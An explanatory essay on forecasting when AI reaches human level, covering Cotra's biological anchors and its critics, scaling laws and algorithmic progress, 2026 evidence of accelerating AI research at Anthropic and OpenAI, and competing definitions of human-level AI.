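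Cotra was more unsure about the horizon length, H, than about any other input. Short horizons might be enough if a model could learn long tasks as chains of short ones, or if people could judge its early steps without waiting for the outcome. A customer-service model can learn most replies without waiting for the end of the call. But she thought a transformative model would probably need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, and evolution may have taken many generations to produce that ability. Each trial of that ability might therefore last months or years.

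A simple calculation in the report shows how uncertain the average horizon was. Suppose training covers skills with horizons from one second to 32 years, and a fixed fraction of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if the fraction is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%.

The genome anchor uses a long horizon but far fewer parameters, 750 million, to match the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched for compact genomes that could grow large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. She also pointed out that if so few parameters were enough, training a model to learn new video games as fast as people do would have cost a few million dollars, yet nobody had managed it. She estimated that it would cost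 $200 million with a typical network, which would explain why nobody had.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, trials of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
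| Neural network, long horizon | Trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

### From a brain to a price

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. With a single central value for each input, the calculation runs:

1. The brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the tenfold allowance raises this to 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.
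2. Cotra assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.
3. The model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 trials, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴.
4. Each trial lasts 8.8 subjective hours, about 32,000 seconds, so training takes 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra used a range of values for each input and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual economic output. The date therefore depends on how quickly the cost falls and how much developers will pay.

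### From a price to a year

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises Cotra's projections:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, after 50 years.
- Algorithmic progress halves the computing needed every two to three years. The total gain has a limit, from tenfold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for evolution.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of US GDP. That limit was about $200 billion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

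The price of computing had recently been halving only every three to four years, but Cotra expected new chips to restore the older, faster rate. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the computing needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader problem, and she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the forecast. The limit on spending had a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of US GDP at its height.

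At these rates, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2044. If prices and computing needs both halve every 2.5 years, each falls about 780-fold in 24 years, cutting the cost from $300 quadrillion to about $500 billion. The spending limit, 1% of US GDP, is about $410 billion by then, and the cost falls below it within months. If computing needs instead halve every two years, the date is about 2042, and if they halve every three years, it is about 2046.

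The horizon makes a bigger difference. The medians for short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. With falling prices and better algorithms together halving the cost every 15 months, that is a gap of about 29 years, or longer if progress reaches one of its limits first.

Combining all the anchors, Cotra got about an 8% chance that the computing would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if training took more computing than the evolution anchor. She also thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it by later dates, because researchers would have had time to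 find other approaches.

Cotra introduced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* and called the numbers "very much in flux". The median was still fairly stable when Scott Alexander tried other inputs in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of the report for Astral Codex Ten. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and no weight to one of the others, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes offset each other, so the test doesn't show that the date would stay stable if a single rate were badly wrong.

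### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His first example was Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, slightly early, computers reached the speed Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive.

Cotra's supporters could answer that Moravec had overlooked training. Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with the brain itself. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody understands how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought. Without that understanding,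 we can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other uses. He had the same objection to comparisons with evolution, since researchers looking for a better design work very differently from natural selection.

Alexander made a similar point with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Assuming that ship length doubles every 18 years, and with some deliberate fudging, the scientist arrives at 2052. The arithmetic is fine, but size has little to do with whether a ship can leave the Earth.

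Yudkowsky also rejected the way Cotra handled new methods. She assumed that computing needs halve at a steady rate, which implies that old methods could match new ones with enough extra computing. By his reckoning, her rate meant that someone using 2006 techniques could reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the computing, which he thought was plainly false. He expected the first human-level AI to come from an approach that nobody yet knew, and probably sooner than Cotra predicted.

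The chess programs Christiano discussed in reply support both sides. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the actual winner's computing. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware had contributed more than software. But no realistic amount of computing would have brought the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. A halving time therefore measures how fast the computing needed for an old achievement falls, and may be a poor guide to the computing needed for a new one. Cotra's main evidence, the image-classifier study, tracked the computing needed to match a score from 2012, whereas human-level AI would be a new achievement.

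Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied to the point about watts that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power, if machines had insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and if they were now approaching the brain's power level, provided nobody had a better measure. He thought computing met these conditions. This is a good answer to the claim that the choice of computing is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that human-level ability will arrive at ten times the brain's speed, because computing can track progress well even if we don't know how much of it is needed.

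Alexander found Yudkowsky's two main criticisms persuasive, but thought they mostly made the forecast more uncertain. A new approach could need more computing than current ones, as deep learning had needed more than Moravec expected. He was also impressed by the observation that natural designs usually beat human ones by a limited factor, and by the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that new methods tend to appear once there is enough computing to develop them. The report barely changed his mind, since its date of 2052 was close to what surveys and prediction sites had already led him to expect.

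### Bounds on the date

Karnofsky thought critics were asking too much of the method. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, conceded that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra costed. He also agreed that computing probably isn't the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. In his view it could still show which probabilities are reasonable:

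| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

His main argument was that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute". They could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain, on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computing, and they would have had 40 years to solve other problems.

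This answers Yudkowsky only on how late AI is likely to arrive. For that, Karnofsky needs only to estimate an amount of computing that would be enough, even if the method wasted most of it and machines used computing differently from brains. Evolution produced human intelligence, so repeating evolution on a computer should work in principle.

The argument is weaker for the highest estimate, the evolution anchor. Karnofsky wrote that by 2100 developers could afford as many computations as all animals in history had performed. On Cotra's projections, they could buy about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP by then. Algorithmic progress would make this equivalent to up to 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, a fifth of the evolution anchor, which is close enough given how rough the numbers are. But if simulating the environment brought the total to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, developers would fall short by a factor of 50,000. They would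 also have to design a simulated environment that favored intelligence, and no amount of computing would guarantee that they succeeded.

Karnofsky can't use the biological anchors to answer Yudkowsky's complaint that Cotra's dates were too late. The anchors estimate how much computing would be enough, so they can't rule out a method that needs far less. Karnofsky accepted that a breakthrough could bring transformative AI much sooner. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at no more than 50% because he judged that too many uncertain things would have to go right in 15 years, including assembling the training data.

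In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the direction but not the reason. No new approach had replaced deep learning, which had advanced faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander also found that the stranger anchors had hardly mattered, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same forecast.

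### Later revisions and other people's inputs

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, two years after the original report. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, John Crox recalculated Davidson's model in 2025 using measured growth rates and got 2030, mostly because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected.

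Using other forecasters' inputs in Cotra's model pushed its date back. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions covered the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, so its median moved from 2052 to somewhere between 2070 and 2100.

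The superforecasters' own median probability that annual economic growth would exceed 15% at some point by 2100 was only 2.75%, while the experts' was 19%. Growth of 15% is a lower bar than the 30% Cotra had in mind for transformative AI. The superforecasters' estimates of prices, spending and algorithms can't explain the gap between 2.75% and the model's 60%, because the model already used them. They must have doubted either that Cotra's anchors are high enough or that AI will transform the economy once developers can afford to train it.

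## How much more capable does extra computing power make a machine?

Brain-based forecasts use only one point on the curve that links computing power to ability, the point where a machine matches a person. The rest of the curve determines whether ten more years of hardware growth would bring a small improvement or an enormous one, and whether a machine with a tenth of the brain's computing power would be nearly as able as a person or nearly useless.

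Let C be the computing that goes into a machine and A its ability on some scale. Forecasters have assumed several relations between the two, sometimes without stating them:

| Relation | Formula | Effect of doubling C | Over time, if C doubles every T years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | A = aC | Ability doubles | Ability doubles every T years |
| Power law | A = aC^b | Ability grows by a factor of 2^b | Ability doubles every T/b years |
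| Logarithmic | A = a + b log₂ C | Ability rises by b points | Ability rises by b points every T years |
| Power law towards a limit | error = E + kC^(−b) | The removable error shrinks by a factor of 2^b | Error approaches E ever more slowly |
| Threshold | A jumps when C passes K | Nothing, except at K | A long flat stretch, then a jump |

Thirty years of doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power, C, by about a million. Ability, A, would grow a millionfold under the proportional relation, a thousandfold under a power law with exponent b = 0.5, and by 20 equal steps under the logarithmic relation. Which relation fits depends partly on the scale used for A, because a score proportional to C becomes logarithmic in C when it is converted to a log scale. A claim that returns to computing are "logarithmic" therefore means little without the units for ability.

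### The argument from exhaustive search

An old argument against hardware-based forecasts starts from code-breaking. Suppose a machine has to find a secret n-bit key by trying every possibility. There are 2ⁿ keys, so a machine that tries S keys a second for t seconds can cover n = log₂(St) bits. Doubling the speed adds one bit. A machine that can just crack a 40-bit key in a day would need to be about a million times faster to crack a 60-bit key in the same time. If thinking were a search of this kind, exponential growth in hardware speed would bring only linear growth in the size of the problems a machine could solve.

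The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to methods that check every candidate, and many useful methods don't. If the number of steps in a calculation grows with the square of the problem's size, each doubling of speed makes the largest solvable problem 41% bigger, so exponential growth in hardware speed brings exponential growth in problem size.

Chess is somewhere in between. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead (by one player) takes about 35 times as much computation, or just over five doublings of speed. A standard technique called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best, each further move then takes only about six times as much computation, or two and a half doublings.

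A training program calculates which way to nudge every parameter in a neural network to reduce the error, rather than searching exhaustively through the possible settings. That calculation takes only about twice as much computing as running the network once. An exhaustive search would be impossible, because a network with a billion parameters has 2^1,000,000,000 possible settings even if each parameter can take only two values, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. We therefore can't use the one-more-bit argument to predict how quickly trained networks improve with more computing, and have to look at how much they have improved in the past.

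### Chess, weather and oil

Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points to its rating, and less among the very strongest programs, whose games mostly end in draws. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. A 60-point lead therefore gives only a modest advantage, an average score of about 58.5%. But at 60 points per doubling, climbing from 1,800 (a good club player) to 2,800 (a world champion) takes about 17 doublings, or roughly 100,000 times the speed, and hardware became that much faster within a few decades.

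Programs that learn to play can gain more per doubling of computing power. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) reports results from training many programs of different sizes to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Over much of the range, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of their games, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points.

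In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso used historical records of computing power and performance to look for the same pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. Performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially, whereas economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs.

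That is good evidence for the logarithmic relation on the scales those fields use, but weaker evidence that computing power caused the gains, since programs and methods were improving over the same years as the computers. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Grace's data were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of that gain.

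### Scaling laws for language models

Language models provide a much cleaner test, because developers can train many models the same way and vary only their size and the amount of training data. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

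Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law as computing power increases. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven powers of ten. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power cut the loss by about 11%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

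L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which a developer can lower with more computing power.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP. The best use of additional compute is to increase N in proportion to C^0.45 and D in proportion to C^0.55. Both reducible terms of the loss then shrink in proportion to C^(−0.154), so halving them takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take about 5 × 10²⁵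 FLOP and lower the total loss only to 1.81. If training compute doubles every six months, that increase would take a little over three years.

The factor of 90 is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from DeepMind's charts, and their exponents imply a factor of about 50.

A small drop in loss can bring a large change in what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the losses of several models on a set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing before it answered. Models below 0.8 have made major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical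 probability of 40% (e^(−0.91)), and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, while particular abilities can look more like thresholds. One likely reason is that small errors compound over long tasks. If a single mistake ruins a 50-step task, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 8% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. A forecaster who knows next year's computing budget can predict the loss quite well, but can't work out from it when a machine will be able to do a given job.

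### Brains and networks on one scale

The formula for loss can't say how much computing would match a person, because nobody has trained a person on the same text under the same conditions. A cruder model covers brains as well. Like Cotra's lifetime anchor, it treats a lifetime of learning as a training run, and it puts the result on the same list as the training compute of artificial networks:

| System | Operations in learning or training | Abilities |
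| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Simple movement and feeding |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Flying, foraging |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Labelling pictures |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Ambush, play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Using tools, planning |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Human language |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

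The order looks about right, and in 2022 the model's author used it to predict that machines would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. But an order is easy to get right when the entries range over fourteen powers of ten, and it doesn't show how much ability increases with computing. The order would be the same whether ability were proportional to computing or to its logarithm. Comparing Go with catching mice also takes a lot of judgement.

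Elephants are a problem for the model because they have about three times as many neurons as people. The reply is that most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the great majority have few connections, and that its cerebral cortex has fewer neurons than ours. That is plausible, but it requires deciding which computing counts. The original list also includes the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which had performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations without acquiring any ability, because computing contributes to intelligence only when it is used to run a method that learns.

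### Separating hardware from method

Effective compute combines two factors, the physical computing and the gain in efficiency from better methods since some reference year.

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest experiments had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. Many readers concluded that progress would be faster than they had thought. Others concluded that it would be slower, because if the achievements of those years had taken far more computing than people realised, each doubling must have contributed less. The price of computing was also falling much more slowly than its use was growing, so most of the growth came from rising budgets and couldn't last.

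*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, contains the best-known estimate of the gain from better methods. From more than 200 results on two standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the computing needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval five to 14 months). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, used ability across many benchmarks instead of loss. Its estimates of algorithmic progress were higher but broadly consistent with the earlier work. The 3.2-fold yearly gain from the falling price of answering science questions is equivalent to a halving every seven months.

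The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a more direct measurement. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The time has therefore halved about every five months over roughly two years.

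All these estimates express progress as a single factor, which may be a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. By removing important innovations from small models one at a time, they explained a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature multiplied that by less than ten again. Most of the missing gain came from methods that help more as models grow, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Including these effects, they could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold.

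Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at some starting amount of computing. As computing, C, increases, the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. After computing grows by a factor of x, the old method needs x^(b/a − 1) times as much computing as the new one to match its performance. If b is 20% larger than a, the new method is ten times as efficient after a 100,000-fold increase in computing, and a hundred times as efficient after a ten-billion-fold increase.

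If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a forecaster can't just multiply hardware growth by efficiency growth, because efficiency growth partly depends on hardware growth. If spending on computing slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too. The speedrun seems to be evidence against this dependence, since its gains came at a small, fixed scale. But it measures time on particular chips, so contestants can also improve their times by fitting their code to those chips, and the efficiency gains that many people find by tuning one small model may not carry over to large ones.

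### Computing spent on the answer

A trained model can also do better by using more compute when it answers, for example to work through a problem in writing, try several approaches or check its own result. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play with no loss of strength. Two systems with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in capability, as can a single system when it uses different amounts of compute to answer.

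This became much more important in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In reinforcement learning a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The stage comes after pretraining and leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. This is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted to many benchmarks:

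| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost equal loss, but their scores on the index differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

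Anyone who ranked these models by pretraining compute alone would put them in the wrong order. Adding the operations used in reinforcement learning would help but would still leave out the computing a model uses to answer. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The largest training runs had probably passed that level in 2025, so a forecaster who followed only the size of training runs would have missed a year of rapid improvement.

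### Anthropic's acceleration

From August to October 2026, the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to extracts reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw training-compute figures, results for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

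The main public evidence is the AECI, an index whose scores have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's findings as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Training compute may well have kept growing, but its growth did not speed up as the growth in ability did.

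A rough calculation shows how much methods would have to improve to explain that. It assumes that the index rises by a fixed amount for every doubling of effective compute, and that Anthropic used to match the general trends, with physical computing growing fourfold a year and efficiency 3.2-fold. Together these gave 3.7 doublings of effective compute a year. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate needs seven doublings a year. Physical computing still provides two, so better methods must provide the other five, a 32-fold gain in efficiency each year. At the low end of the confidence interval, 1.5 times, the gain would be about 11-fold. Either Anthropic's methods really have improved this fast, or the index no longer tracks effective compute as it used to, perhaps because reinforcement learning raises test scores with so little compute.

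METR attributed most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The public evidence is thinner. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In July, METR (2026) had noted that code output, which had risen eightfold at Anthropic, is hard to translate into research productivity. When METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun by themselves, with up to $10,000 per run, the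 best two sped it up by only about 1% and 1.5%. This suggests that AI working alone wasn't yet contributing much, but it doesn't contradict the later finding, since METR was told that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and the newest internal models are stronger.

METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

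dprkay (2026) redrew the same chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump matters for forecasting because it doesn't repeat every year.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more damaging objection in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants for the first speed-up, because they weren't good enough then. The second may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in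 three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR acknowledged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has happened since. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation looks at least as good as METR's for the first few months, and METR's claim about the later months rests largely on redacted data. The disagreement matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by July.

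### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 are a useful comparison because reinforcement learning can't explain a change in pretraining loss. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, analysed them with colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in computing power would make the yearly fall smaller over time.

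The choice of trend line makes a large difference to any forecast date. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is much harder to convert into computing power, because nobody knows the floor for this set of code. Suppose the reducible loss, meaning the part above the floor, shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is compute, as in DeepMind's formula. The fall would then take about three times the effective compute if the floor were zero, and about 75 times as much if it were 0.6. DeepMind fitted its exponent to different text, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that the same fall in loss could require very different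 amounts of compute.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) gives a similar account, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity took effect within a few months. In support of this account, the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Such a backlog would produce a steep fall in the loss without any lasting change in the pace of research.

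Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. The set of test code is small, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That would have hidden some of the progress in 2024 and exaggerated the later acceleration.

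The measure would become even less reliable if regulators or companies used it to limit development, as Pachocki proposes. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing one. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to catch. They also warn that under a limit on loss, developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted. Until then the loss would stay flat, so a forecaster watching it would see no progress.

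Even with honest measurement, the steep line can't continue for long. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, and no model can predict code perfectly. If gw is right about the backlog, the line will flatten much sooner. It may be a fair guide to OpenAI's next model or two, but extending it over several years will give dates that are far too early.

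## What counts as human-level, and how far does the date move with the definition?

Forecasters must choose which level of performance counts as human before they can use a trend in computing power, loss or test scores to predict when machines will match people. They have set that level as low as five minutes of convincing conversation and as high as outperforming the world's best research team.

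### The main definitions

Alan Turing proposed the oldest definition in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of 10⁹ bits would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but GPT-4.5 could not do most people's jobs.

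Later definitions are mostly about work. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance. One expert still replied that he or she couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs most people do.

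AI Impacts kept the name HLMI for its own surveys but made the target much harder. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on its first survey, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts instead asked some respondents about the "full automation of labour", which arrives once it is possible to build machines that do every job better and more cheaply than people. In later versions of both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

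AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI in a third, more recent sense, to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. Transformative AI, the target of Cotra's biological anchors, is defined by its effect on the economy rather than by a human level of ability.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most popular term and the vaguest. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could serve wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. At Google DeepMind, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single finishing line with a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels:

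- Level 1, "Emerging", is roughly equal to an unskilled person.
- Level 2, "Competent", reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert", reaches the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", reaches the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone.

Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance, so a program can rate highly on a single task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of their scheme in which the chess machine Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso. General systems of about 2024 were only at the Emerging level.

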